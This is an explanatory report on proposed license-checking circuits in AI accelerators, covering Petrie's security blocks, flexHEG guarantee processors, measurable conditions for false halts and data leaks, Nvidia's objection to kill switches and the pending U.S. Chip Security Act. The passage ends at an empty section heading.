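# Keeping license-checking hardware in AI chips from blocking legitimate use or leaking data

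## How license-checking hardware in AI chips works

License-checking hardware is a proposed circuit that lets an AI chip run only while the chip holds a recent license, a digitally signed message that allows it to do a set amount of work or run for a set time. AI governance researchers have suggested it as a way to make stolen or smuggled chips useless, and to let a regulator or a group of governments withhold computing power from dangerous projects. The issuer is the party or group whose keys sign licenses, and the owner is the lawful operator of the chips. Most writing on the subject is about how to stop people from running chips without a license, but the hardware also creates risks for owners who have done nothing wrong. It can stop their chips as well as smuggled ones, and the messages it sends out of a data center could carry more than license requests.

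The chips are AI accelerators, processors designed for the large volume of arithmetic that AI models require. The usual example in this literature is Nvidia's H100. An accelerator runs firmware, the low-level software that controls a device underneath any program the owner loads. A manufacturer can put a license check into firmware, which it can update on chips already sold, or into fixed circuitry, which nobody can change after the chip leaves the factory.

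License checking relies mainly on two ideas from cryptography, public-key signatures and nonces. The issuer signs each license with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it. A chip can therefore check a license without storing any secret. But a signature does not show that a license is new, so someone could record a valid license and submit it again, which is called a replay attack. A common defense is a nonce, a value used only once. The chip sends a new nonce with each license request and accepts only a license signed for that nonce.

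### One license, step by step

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed scattering thousands of small circuits called security blocks across each accelerator. Each block works independently and allows one necessary chip function to run only while the block holds a valid license.

When a chip powers up, each license-checking block has a usage allowance of zero. This allowance is a counter that controls whether the block lets work through. The block generates a 128-bit nonce with a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose small timing variations supply random bits. Other logic on the chip, possibly one of the microcontrollers that Nvidia's chips already contain, collects the nonces from all the blocks and exports them, most likely to the chip's owner, who forwards them to the license issuer. If the issuer approves, it signs a license for each nonce and returns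 it. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit, and raises its allowance if the license is valid.

Petrie treats everything outside the block as untrusted. A hostile network or a careless operator can lose or delay a license but cannot forge one. That is enough to keep unlicensed users out, but a lawful owner's work stops when licenses go missing or arrive late.

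The random nonce makes replay hopeless in practice. Petrie assumes 36 trillion past licenses and puts the chance that a new nonce matches one of them at about 10⁻²⁵. (The footnote behind this figure multiplies 1,000 blocks per chip by a million chips, two licenses a day and five years, which comes to 3.6 trillion. The larger total fits 10,000 blocks per chip. The chance is negligible either way.)

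Four rules govern the allowance:

1. It starts at zero when the chip powers on.
2. It rises by a specified amount when the block receives a valid license.
3. It falls by one with each operation that the block authorizes.
4. When it reaches zero, the block halts the function it controls.

Because of the starting value, a reboot or power cut wipes out any remaining allowance, and every block needs a new license before the chip can do useful work again. The countdown measures work rather than time, so someone has to estimate how many operations a block will perform over the days that Petrie suggests a license should last. A block on a busy path would use up the same allowance faster than one on a quiet path, so the issuer would have to size licenses for the busiest blocks or let blocks renew at different times.

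The function that a block controls can be very simple, as long as the chip cannot compute correctly without it. Petrie's minimal example is a switch that sends a data packet left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. Other blocks could control addition. Someone trying to run an unlicensed chip would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them, while the lawful owner needs practically all of them to work all the time.

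The blocks would take up little silicon area. The largest part of a block is the circuit that checks signatures under ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm, and engineers have built compact versions with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the number in an H100, and Petrie estimates that they would occupy about the same share of the die's area. Thousands of extra circuits could still complicate the chip's physical layout.

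Petrie would also mix several kinds of block on one chip, so that no single weakness unlocks all of it. One variant replaces the random nonce with the block's ID and a running count of licenses, because the integrity of a random number generator is difficult to verify. The block stores the count by permanently altering components called antifuses, and about 2,000 antifuse bits would cover daily licenses for five years. Another variant uses secret keys that the block shares with the issuer, in case quantum computers break ECDSA. A third relies on a long stored secret and no cryptographic algorithm. However, mixing variants gives the owner more designs to audit, any of which could contain a fault that stops the chip.

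### Why the design relies on expiry

A chip with an expiring license stops working unless it receives a new one, so a smuggler gains nothing by blocking licenses. Engineers call this arrangement a deadman's switch. The alternative is to leave chips running and send an "off" command when needed. Petrie rejects this design because no such command can reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown location, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that whoever holds the chip controls what information reaches it and can block a stop command to keep it running.

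The drawback is that the chip is off by default, and its lawful owner has to keep renewing the license to use it. The chip can't distinguish a broken network link from a decision to cut the owner off. Although the design contains no stop command, the issuer can decline to renew the license, which gives it a kill switch, meaning a way for someone other than the owner to stop the chip.

### What the design promises the owner

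Petrie's primary security objective is to prevent the unauthorized use of large numbers of chips (10,000 or more). Petrie also requires that nobody be able to exploit the license-checking blocks to "block legitimate usage of chips" or to "secretly exfiltrate data from chips or manipulate computations". These are the right harms to name, but a designer or auditor would still need them restated as testable conditions.

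The rest of the paper deals mainly with people trying to unlock chips. The main adversary it considers is a clandestine project with a billion dollars and hardware expertise, and the more ambitious one is a nation state. Some of the countermeasures also protect owners. Petrie recommends auditing the final design and taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips, to find changes secretly made during design or manufacture. Backup copies of the signing keys prevent the chips from being permanently disabled if the original keys are destroyed. For network failures, Petrie suggests licenses that last for days and emergency routes such as satellite links or physically transported storage devices.

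Petrie briefly acknowledges two problems in the closing discussion. Sending out the nonces requires roughly 10 kB of outgoing data, which Petrie accepts may worry operators of data centers that have no outside connection. Flaws in the blocks could also stop lawful use. Petrie responds that designers can apply the techniques that already work for the many other ready-made circuits in a chip. That response is reasonable but incomplete, because these blocks, unlike ordinary circuits, are designed to stop the chip when a message fails to arrive.

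### Earlier and neighboring designs

The security block grew out of simpler proposals. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required an operating license, that license was current. CNAS argued that leading chips already had many of the necessary features and that the hard part was resisting physical tampering. It estimated that the work would take leading firms 18 months to four years.

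*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version called offline licensing that could be deployed sooner, as a firmware update. The chip first confirms that its manufacturer signed the firmware. It then searches its memory for a license that names that chip, has a higher number than any license it has already used, grants a reasonable number of clock cycles and carries a valid signature. If it finds one, it records the license number as used and counts down the cycles until the allowance runs out. The paper's sample license grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under six days on a chip running at two billion cycles a second.

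This design guards against replay by keeping a record of used license numbers. Because the chip needs no fresh nonce, a lawful owner can store several licenses in advance and keep it working through a long outage. Petrie lists such stockpiling as a weakness, because owners could carry on after the regulator had stopped issuing licenses. The 2025 design mostly gives up this reserve by tying each license to a nonce that the block has just generated. The 2024 paper had already described that approach as a fallback for chips without enough secure memory to keep the record.

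Petrie thought a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six months, and concluded from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 probably had the required security features. The design was vulnerable to physical attack because the check happened in only one place, so anyone who defeated it there would unlock the whole chip. Spreading the check across thousands of blocks was meant to address this.

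Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed a different design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. It puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which can be audited. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read all the data and instructions that pass in either direction. It can produce verified claims about the chip's work, such as that a model took less than a stated amount of computation to train, without revealing the details. The device can also enforce rules, though this is optional. The power to set those rules could belong to anyone from the owner alone to a group of states, with a required number of them signing together.

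A license requirement is one of many possible rules in this scheme. It might apply only to very large training runs, or to all use of the chip, which Petrie and colleagues acknowledge would amount to a remote off-switch. To soften this, they suggest baseline rules under which the chip always permits certain computations, even without a current license. The guarantee processor could also require a firmware update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months, and block the chip if the owner had not installed it.

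*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares the two designs with a third option, adapting the performance counters that chips already contain. Security blocks are harder to defeat when there are many of them, but they are exposed across the chip with no single protective boundary. A guarantee processor is easier to enclose, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much routing all of a chip's traffic through it would slow the chip. Existing counters are the cheapest option and the weakest, because firmware can access them and they were designed for debugging.

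Ansari ranks the designs by how well they resist tampering. An owner worried about confidentiality would instead compare how much data the hardware can access and how easy it is to inspect. A security block only needs to handle the data that passes through its own small function, but there are thousands of these blocks inside the computing logic. The guarantee processor can access far more data, but it is a single component and its design is meant to be fully open source, so an owner would at least know which part to inspect.

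### Whether anyone has built one

The public record up to December 2026 contains no working prototype of the security block or the guarantee processor, and no AI accelerator on sale that stops without a current license of this kind. The most direct evidence is Ansari's survey of April 2026, which rated 20 governance mechanisms by readiness. It placed hardware off-switches, flexHEG and on-chip metering of computation in the "requires R&D" tier, for technically plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, July 2026) also describes enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals, but it relies on earlier surveys and so adds little independent confirmation. The mechanism it proposes slows a chip by restricting its memory system instead of halting it. This cut performance by up to 80%, but only in a simulation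 of an Nvidia A100.

Nvidia has denied having such hardware, writing in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The company has commercial reasons to write that, and a private prototype could exist without appearing in any of these sources.

Intel On Demand, a commercial product, requires customers to buy licenses to unlock certain functions of a chip (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). It shows that customers will accept some license checks in hardware, but losing an optional feature is much less serious than losing the whole processor. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, the paper that cites this example, describes research on licensing for AI chips as nascent.

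Recent U.S. news about "chip security" mostly concerns location tracking, which readers can easily mistake for licensing. Reuters reported in 2025 that Representative Bill Foster was planning a bill to track chips and stop them from booting without a proper license under export controls. The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors, is narrower. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 calls for a mechanism to verify whether an exported chip has gone somewhere it should not (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Periodic inspections of a customer's site could satisfy this requirement. In mid-November Congress was still negotiating the bill as part of the annual defense act.

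Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) reports that Foster has said Nvidia privately called the measures feasible. The CAIS Action Fund, which argues for the bill, points to working prototypes on H100 chips. Both statements are about locating chips, so they are not evidence that a manufacturer can put thousands of license checks inside a processor and keep it running for the people entitled to use it.

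## What the hardware must never do, stated as conditions that can be checked

Petrie's objective, that nobody can use the license blocks to stop lawful work, leak data or alter results, is too absolute to test. Every circuit fails sometimes, and a chip that sends out any message at all reveals at least that someone has switched it on. A designer needs a number wherever perfection is impossible, and an auditor needs to know what observation would prove a failure. Four conditions supply both:

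1. A chip that holds a valid license runs, and false halts stay below a stated rate. A false halt is a stoppage of a chip that should be running under the published rules.
2. Nobody halts a chip except under a published rule.
3. The messages that leave the chip reveal nothing about the owner's data beyond a stated limit.
4. The chip's results are identical with and without the license blocks.

The table gives each condition a short name and lists who or what could break it. An insider is someone with authorized access at the issuer, the manufacturer or the data center.

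| Condition | Who or what could break it | What would show the breach |
|---|---|---|
| False-halt limit | Plain error, such as a faulty block or a lost license; an outsider who knocks the issuer's servers offline; a manufacturer that ships a defective batch | Logs of chips that stopped when they should have been running, in numbers above the stated rate |
| Published rules only | An issuer that ignores or refuses requests without grounds; an insider who signs an unpublished rule; a manufacturer that builds in a secret stop command | A stoppage that no published rule and no documented fault explains |
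| Leak limit | A manufacturer or insider who hides data in the nonces; an issuer that signs an update making the chip report more; an outsider who watches the timing of requests; a design error | Outgoing messages that change when only the owner's data has changed |
| Same results | A manufacturer or insider who alters the arithmetic; an issuer whose licenses run out at different moments across the chip; an outsider who induces faults; a block that halts badly | Different outputs from the same inputs |

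### Making each condition measurable

The acceptable false-halt rate depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose a data center trains one model on 10,000 chips and any stopped chip interrupts the run. One false halt per 100 chip-years would interrupt the run 100 times a year. To keep interruptions to one a year, the rate has to fall to one per 10,000 chip-years. If each chip has 10,000 blocks and needs all of them, each block can cause a false halt only once per 100 million years of operation on average.

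An average also doesn't show how many chips stop at once. If an outage at the issuer stops all 10,000 chips once in ten years, the average is the same as if 1,000 chips stopped each year on scattered days. A company that serves customers from those chips could use spare capacity to cover the scattered stoppages, but not the outage. The requirement should therefore also limit how many chips can stop together and for how long.

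Testing can support only modest claims about the rate of false halts. If a fleet runs for N chip-years without a false halt, and halts are independent of one another, the owner can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/N per chip-year. Showing that the rate is below one per 100 chip-years would take 1,000 chips about 110 days without a false halt, and showing that it is below one per 10,000 would take 10,000 chips three years without one. No new design will have that record, so the first buyers will have to accept a looser limit or negotiate compensation for stoppages.

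Checking the published-rule condition requires records, because the chip can't distinguish a refusal from a failed connection. The owner could keep a time-stamped copy of every license request, and the issuer could commit to answering each one by a deadline, with either a license or a signed refusal that cites a rule and its publication date. If the deadline passes without an answer, the issuer has to document a fault or admit a breach, since it is the party that can inspect the licensing servers.

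The strictest form of the leak limit is called non-interference. Let O(d, r) be everything the license circuit sends out, including the timing, when the owner's data is d and all other inputs, such as licenses and random values, are r. Non-interference requires O(d, r) = O(d′, r) for every r and every pair of data sets d and d′. An engineer can look for violations in simulation by fixing the random values, changing the workload and comparing the outgoing messages.

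Petrie's block design doesn't meet this strict standard. The usage allowance falls with each operation, so a busy chip needs a new license sooner, and the issuer can infer something about how hard the chip has been working from when the request arrives. If a request can come in any minute of the day, its timing carries up to log₂(1,440) ≈ 10.5 bits. Sending requests on a fixed schedule would remove most of this leak.

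The limit also has to reflect what the data is worth. A chip with 1,000 blocks and 128-bit nonces sends 16 kB per renewal, so 10,000 such chips renewing daily would send 160 MB a day. Even if every bit carried stolen data, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 17 years. But a 256-bit key that unlocks the model would fit in two nonces, so a volume limit that protects the model may not protect the key.

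The obvious way to check for identical results is to compare them with a simulation of the same chip that has plain wires in place of the blocks. Manufacturing real chips without the blocks would create the unlicensed hardware that the scheme is supposed to prevent. The chip and the simulation must also do arithmetic in the same order. AI chips round their numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, which could look like tampering.

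Expiry needs a separate test because blocks on the same chip may use up their allowances at different times, so one function could stop while others continue. If that happens, the chip must report an error and discard the unfinished calculation, since an owner can recover much more easily from a stopped job than from an unnoticed wrong answer.

### How the conditions compare with the flexHEG requirements

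In his February 2025 talk *flexHEG*, David Dalrymple (known as Davidad) proposed five criteria for the design built around a guarantee processor. Dalrymple is a program director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which commissioned the flexHEG reports. The criteria divide control between the device's owner and a governing authority. The owner should be able to trust the device on confidentiality and integrity, meaning that nobody reads or tampers with the owner's data. The governing authority should be able to trust the device on availability, so that the authority can prevent certain computations even if a foreign government is secretly helping the owner to resist.

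The hardware must keep the owner's data protected after any future firmware update. An auditor would normally test the leak limit only on the current firmware, but later firmware may behave differently, and the party that signs the updates may be the one the owner distrusts. The guarantee therefore has to rest on something that no update can change, such as the absence of any wire between the owner's data and the outgoing messages. Security blocks in fixed circuitry can meet this condition more easily because they accept no updates. A guarantee processor is harder to trust because it reads everything that enters or leaves the AI chip.

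Davidad also wants every core function to work behind an air gap, with no outside connection, or behind a one-way link that physically lets data in but not out. In the talk's example, a device would verify its location using authenticated satellite signals passed in by an antenna, without reporting to anyone. Davidad argues that operators of very high-risk AI systems will want no outward channel, and a security measure shouldn't force them to open one. Petrie's main block design fails this criterion because its nonces have to leave the chip. The older offline licensing could pass, since it accepts stored licenses without sending a request.

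The owner gets a narrower promise on availability. The hardware may restrict computation only according to "transparently disclosed policies", and the authority must have no "secret lever" to shut an operation down. This is close to the published-rule condition, except that Davidad would allow policies to include confidential data used in security evaluations. An owner whose job stops because of a secret test could read the rule but not check the result, so an independent reviewer would need access to the test.

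The policies could change as often as every ten minutes, which would let the authority respond to an AI emergency. At that speed, a rule could be public and still give owners no time to react, so the published-rule condition needs a notice period as well as disclosure. Other parts of the proposal would help owners more. A required number of key holders (a quorum) would have to approve changes, and the authority could give up a power for good through an update that permanently rules out certain future policies.

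The criteria also create a new risk for owners. Davidad wants a device under physical attack to disable itself permanently and leave no readable data. If an overheated room or a maintenance visit triggers this response by mistake, the owner loses the chip rather than a day's work. The limit on false halts should include a separate, much lower rate for these permanent losses.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists 25 design goals for the same system, several of which protect the owner. The system must contain no backdoors for secret surveillance or control and no intentional security flaws, and third parties must be able to verify that it works as expected. False positives, in which the system wrongly detects tampering or a broken rule, should be rare. The system should not substantially reduce the accelerator's reliability, which may require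 regular maintenance access or a configuration that tolerates partial failures.

"Rare" has no numerical definition here, but Petrie and Aarne give rough figures for cost. They guess that a cost increase might count as a significant burden at 1–2% in typical cases, 5% where regulation requires the hardware, and 20% where it has high-level support. Applying the 1% figure to downtime would allow each chip to be idle for about 88 hours a year. That might be tolerable if the chip were idle for a minute at a time, but not if all the hours came in one outage across a data center.

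None of the 25 goals requires the accelerator's results to stay the same. The rule against control backdoors covers deliberate tampering but would not cover an accidental design error that corrupts a calculation. Davidad's integrity criterion comes closer, though it too concerns people interfering with data.

Petrie and Aarne point out that security hardware spread deeply through an accelerator is harder to disable but also harder for outsiders to audit. They suggest confining the guarantee processor to dedicated areas of the chip whose design the manufacturer can publish. Thousands of license blocks inside the computing logic would not easily fit that arrangement, because an auditor would need to see how each block connects to the proprietary circuits around it.

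### Whether an expiring license is a kill switch

The two sides in the dispute over kill switches often define the term differently. Nvidia objects to built-in controls that can remotely disable GPUs "without user knowledge and consent". An expiring license doesn't fit that description if the buyer knew about it and agreed to it, but it is a kill switch if the term covers any means by which someone other than the owner can stop a chip.

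Suppose a university holds licenses for a week of work and tops them up every day. If the issuer stops responding, the chips will halt six days later, even though nobody has sent a stop command and every circuit is working as designed. In Petrie's design, any chip that restarts before then will halt at once.

It matters to the university who may refuse a license, on what grounds and with how much notice. Baseline rules that always permit certain computations could limit the harm of a refusal. The chip can guarantee notice only for as long as the current license lasts. If an issuer promises 30 days' notice but signs weekly licenses, the owner has to trust the issuer for the other 23 days, and a restart removes even the guaranteed week. To have the chip guarantee all 30 days, the owner needs a 30-day license and an allowance that survives a power cut. Both would also let a smuggler run stolen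 chips for longer, so lawful owners and enforcement agencies will want different license lengths.

Monitoring alone does not create the power to stop a chip. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is an optional service that customers install to track the condition of their GPUs. Nvidia says its measurements are read-only and the software can't change a GPU's configuration. If that is right, the service can't stop a chip, but it could still breach the limit on data leaks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* notes, about such monitoring in general, that power readings can reveal when a company is training a model.

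Monitoring can become part of a kill switch if licenses depend on it. Petrie and Aarne describe a system in which a chip's firmware needs periodic authorization, and the issuer grants it only after auditors receive evidence that the chip followed the rules. A missing report could then stop the chip, even though the monitoring software has no stop function. An audit should therefore cover what the issuer does with each report as well as what the software can do on its own.

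### Nvidia's objection, premise by premise

Nvidia published its objection to kill switches in August 2025, after the Cyberspace Administration of China announced on July 31 that it had summoned the company over alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with U.S. export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions but gave no technical evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied the allegation, also without technical evidence, so buyers could only decide which side to believe.

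Nvidia's first argument is that a kill switch is a single point of failure and would help hackers. Petrie's design spreads the license check over thousands of blocks, but they all depend on the same issuer, so the weak point is the licensing service rather than the chip. The danger also differs from the one Nvidia describes, because in the nonce-based design a thief who stole the signing key could license smuggled chips but could not use the key to stop lawful ones. Stopping lawful chips would require cutting off the issuer or the network. FlexHEG is more exposed, because stolen keys for changing the rules could be enough to halt every chip. Nvidia is therefore largely right about the issuer, and designers have to address its objection there.

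The second premise is that hardwired controls are a permanent flaw beyond the user's control. Nvidia cites Spectre and Meltdown, two processor vulnerabilities that industry and governments moved quickly to address. Manufacturers could reduce those risks with software and firmware updates, but nobody could fix a fault in a license block that can't be updated. However, the issuer also can't later turn such a block against the owner. Designers have to choose between being able to repair the circuit and protecting the owner from whoever controls the repairs.

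Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, could make a fixed circuit a safer choice. Davidad cites a project at DARPA, the U.S. defense research agency, as evidence that engineers can build software with no exploitable bugs, and expects AI to make such proofs much cheaper. Davidad is less sure about protecting hardware from physical and electromagnetic attack. A security block is small enough to be a good candidate for proof, but the proof would cover only the design, not the manufactured chip.

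Nvidia's third premise is that users do not consent, which the company compares to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Disclosing the hardware before the sale partly addresses this, and FlexHEG also allows the owner alone to set the rules. But consent means little if the law requires the hardware in every suitable chip, and a buyer who agrees to today's rules has not agreed to whatever the issuer adds later. Permanent limits on future rules would let buyers know the bounds of what they are agreeing to.

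The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports chip tracking, argues against Nvidia by quoting it as accepting that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". But Nvidia wrote "optional software features". A feature that the law requires isn't optional, so the quotation does not show that Nvidia has conceded the point.

The last premise is the precedent of the Clipper chip, which the U.S. government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but let the government read them with a retained set of keys, an arrangement called key escrow. Nvidia argues that the keys created a central vulnerability, that researchers found fundamental flaws and that the backdoor undermined users' confidence. The best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, mainly hurt the government, because it let users keep the encryption while blocking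 official access. The flaw is better evidence that such controls can fail at their purpose than that they expose lawful users.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund responds that location tracking differs from Clipper in three ways: it needs no new hardware, it can't read the owner's data, and companies would run it openly. Security blocks are new hardware by definition, so the first defense doesn't apply to them. Being unable to read the owner's data is only a design goal for them, because they sit among the circuits that process it. Openness is possible if the manufacturer publishes the design and the issuer publishes its rules. Petrie's main design puts only a public key in the blocks, so unlike Clipper, it has no store of decryption keys that would expose the owner's data if stolen.

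### What the Chip Security Act would and would not require

Supporters of the Chip Security Act, the U.S. bill on detecting smuggled chips, say it rules out kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" them, along with backdoors and spyware. FDD Action, the advocacy arm of a Washington think tank, told lawmakers in its *Action Alert* (2026) that a clause in the bill "ensures" that the required mechanisms do not affect how chips function.

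*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June for the annual defense bill, provides that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would disable a chip outside an approved area. Under this clause, the section does not order the department to require a kill switch, but manufacturers may still build one. A separate clause preserves the department's other export-control powers. A court might still read the wording as a limit on what the department could require under this section.

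A license check that halts a chip clearly hinders its functionality, so the amendment would not direct the department to require one. But it would have the department assess ways of preventing "unauthorized use" of chips, which could include licensing. Huizenga's text requires those assessments to consider the effect on performance and the risk of new vulnerabilities. If a location check fails, the final rule could require a report to the department after allowing reasonable time to repair the mechanism, a much milder consequence than a halt. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States.

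Air-gapped data centers could also comply more easily with the amendment than with a nonce-based license, because the amendment accepts on-site audits, and in some cases signed statements from reliable companies, in place of signals from the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites these alternatives in response to trade associations, which had argued that many data centers could not comply because they have no outside connection.

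The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, has also objected to the tracking requirements on practical grounds. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Representative Foster, however, Nvidia said in technical discussions that tracking is feasible, though it never put that in writing. The association's objection would apply more strongly to license blocks, which have no public prototype.

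The Chip Security Act has had broad support in Congress. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, a copy of the legislative record. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed on December 3 to attach three chip bills to the defense bill, the last approval they needed. The Chip Security Act is one of the three, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report. A senior House Republican released the defense bill's text on December 8. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that it included new requirements for businesses to track their chips.

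The bill had not yet become law, but the House could vote on it within days of the release. Negotiators may have changed the kill-switch clause since June, so anyone relying on it should read the final text. Under the June version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the first requirements on exported chips.

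## Preventing shutdowns caused by faults, outages and lost keys

A lawful owner's chips can stop even when everyone involved wants them to run. A broken circuit, a corrupted message, a network failure or a power cut could leave a chip without a usable license. An expired certificate or a destroyed signing key could stop every chip at once. Most protections against these accidents also let unauthorized users run the chips for longer, so a designer has to decide how much unauthorized use to risk.

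### Defective blocks

Suppose a chip works only if all N of its license-checking blocks work, and each block has a probability p of failing permanently during the chip's working life. If the failures are independent, the chip survives with probability (1 − p)^N. With 10,000 blocks, a failure probability of one in 10,000 per block would disable 63% of chips. A probability of one in 100,000 would disable about 10%, and one in a million would disable just under 1%.

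Even a 1% chip failure rate over five years could be too high for a training run that needs every chip. A fleet of 10,000 would lose about 100 chips in that time, or 20 a year. To meet the earlier target of one interruption a year, each block could have only about a one in 20 million chance of failing over the five years. If a chip had only 1,000 blocks, a chance of one in two million per block would be enough, but an unlicensed user would have fewer circuits to defeat.

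Tolerating a few dead blocks would save far more chips. If each block has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing and the chip can work with up to five dead ones, the loss drops from 63% to about 0.06%. To keep the lock secure, the chip has to switch off the function that a dead block controlled. Otherwise, anyone could unlock the function by breaking its block. The owner then loses a little speed. Chipmakers already sell processors with some units switched off. The H100's die, for example, has 144 main processing units, of which the standard server version uses 132. Losing one more would reduce the chip's computing power by less than 1%. This approach doesn't work for a block on a path that the whole chip shares.

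Letting a chip work with some functions switched off still weakens the lock somewhat, because Petrie relies on a fault in any local part of an AI chip spoiling the overall computation. The loss is small if five blocks in 10,000 can be switched off but very large if half can, so the designer should permanently set the limit before manufacture.

Another option is to build three copies of each block and follow the majority. If each copy has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance that two of the three fail is about three in 100 million, and 0.03% of chips are lost. The extra copies would raise the blocks' total transistor count from 0.5% to 1.5% of an H100's, and the outgoing data would triple if each copy sent its own nonce. Voting doesn't weaken the lock, because an unlicensed user would have to defeat two copies instead of one. However, voting can't help if all three copies share a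 design error, and the voting circuit can fail too.

Redundancy can also make false halts more likely. Petrie suggests giving a block several allowance counters so that a single physical edit can't unlock it. If the block runs only when three counters all agree, counter faults will halt it about three times as often as a block with one. A specification therefore needs to state what happens when copies disagree. Petrie and Aarne propose two-out-of-three voting for guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which would also catch some design errors. They warn that one compromised processor could then sabotage the chip, though this is mainly a danger if the chip stops whenever the processors disagree.

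Sealed enclosures make defects more expensive because nobody can open them for repairs. If each chip has a 1% chance of failing over its life, a sealed rack of 72 chips has a 52% chance of losing at least one. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators, much as solid-state drives include spare memory. They expect spares to work better where chips connect through a central switch than in a grid, such as the one Google's TPUs use, where a failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

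### Failed license checks

A working block can still reject a license that was corrupted in transit. Petrie's design needs a separate license for each block, so small error rates add up. A data center with 10,000 chips, 10,000 blocks per chip and two renewals a day would handle 200 million licenses daily. If one in a million arrives damaged, 200 renewals a day would fail. Requesting those licenses again would fix nearly all of these failures. If the errors are independent, a block would fail both attempts only about once in 14 years across the whole data center. For this to work, a rejected license must leave the block's existing allowance unchanged, and the chip must renew long before that allowance runs out.

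Some of Petrie's alternative blocks can also run out of licenses. In the version that counts licenses, each license uses up one of about 2,000 antifuse bits, so renewals every 12 hours would exhaust the supply in 1,000 days, after which the block could never accept another license. Several blocks would probably share the high-voltage source that writes the bits, so one fault there could stop them all at once and make any calculation that treats their failures as independent inaccurate.

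A security feature could also cause false halts. Petrie suggests adding circuits that reset the block's allowance to zero when they detect a voltage glitch, which attackers use to make a chip skip a check. An ordinary disturbance in the power supply might also trigger these circuits. If each of 10,000 detectors on a chip gave one false alarm in a million years, the chip would halt about once a century, and a fleet of 10,000 such chips would have about 100 halts a year. A halted chip would recover with a new license if the issuer was reachable.

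### Lost connections and the length of a license

If a license lasts V hours and the chip renews it every R hours, a running chip keeps working through any outage shorter than V − R hours. In the worst case, the outage begins just before a renewal, when the license has only V − R hours left. With seven-day licenses and renewals every 12 hours, no running chip stops during an outage of less than 6.5 days. With one-day licenses and the same renewal interval, chips begin to stop after 12 hours, and all have stopped after 24.

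This calculation assumes that each renewal tops the allowance up to a maximum. Under Petrie's rule, each license instead adds a specified amount to the allowance. If every license added seven days and the chip renewed twice a day, the allowance would grow by 13 days each day. After a month, the chip could run for more than a year without another license, outside the issuer's control. To prevent this, the block needs a cap on the allowance, or the issuer has to make each renewal smaller than the first license.

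By the same formula, if someone seizes a data center and keeps the power on, the chips will run for between V − R and V after the issuer stops signing licenses, because they can't distinguish a theft from an outage. Each extra day of outage protection therefore also gives a thief another day of use. In Petrie's main design, a long license doesn't help a thief who unplugs the chips, because losing power resets the allowance to zero.

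Renewing more often is an improvement with smaller drawbacks. Renewing a one-day license every hour, rather than every 12 hours, extends the outage it can cover from 12 hours to 23, while the longest possible unlicensed run stays at one day. This requires 12 times as many signatures and, in blocks that count licenses with antifuses, uses up the antifuses much faster.

Petrie and Aarne recognize that short licenses burden operators. For flexHEG, they suggest sending licenses in through a one-way link and note that any delivery channel would work, so a site would not need an internet connection. Petrie's main design needs two-way traffic because the issuer must receive a new nonce before issuing a license. For the 10,000-chip data center, the nonces would total 1.6 GB and the licenses about 6.4 GB, assuming 64-byte signatures. A 10-megabit-per-second emergency satellite link could carry both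 in just under two hours.

A courier could carry the same data to the issuer on a storage drive and bring the licenses back. The chips would have to stay powered on throughout, because a restart would replace the nonces and make those licenses useless.

### The restart trap

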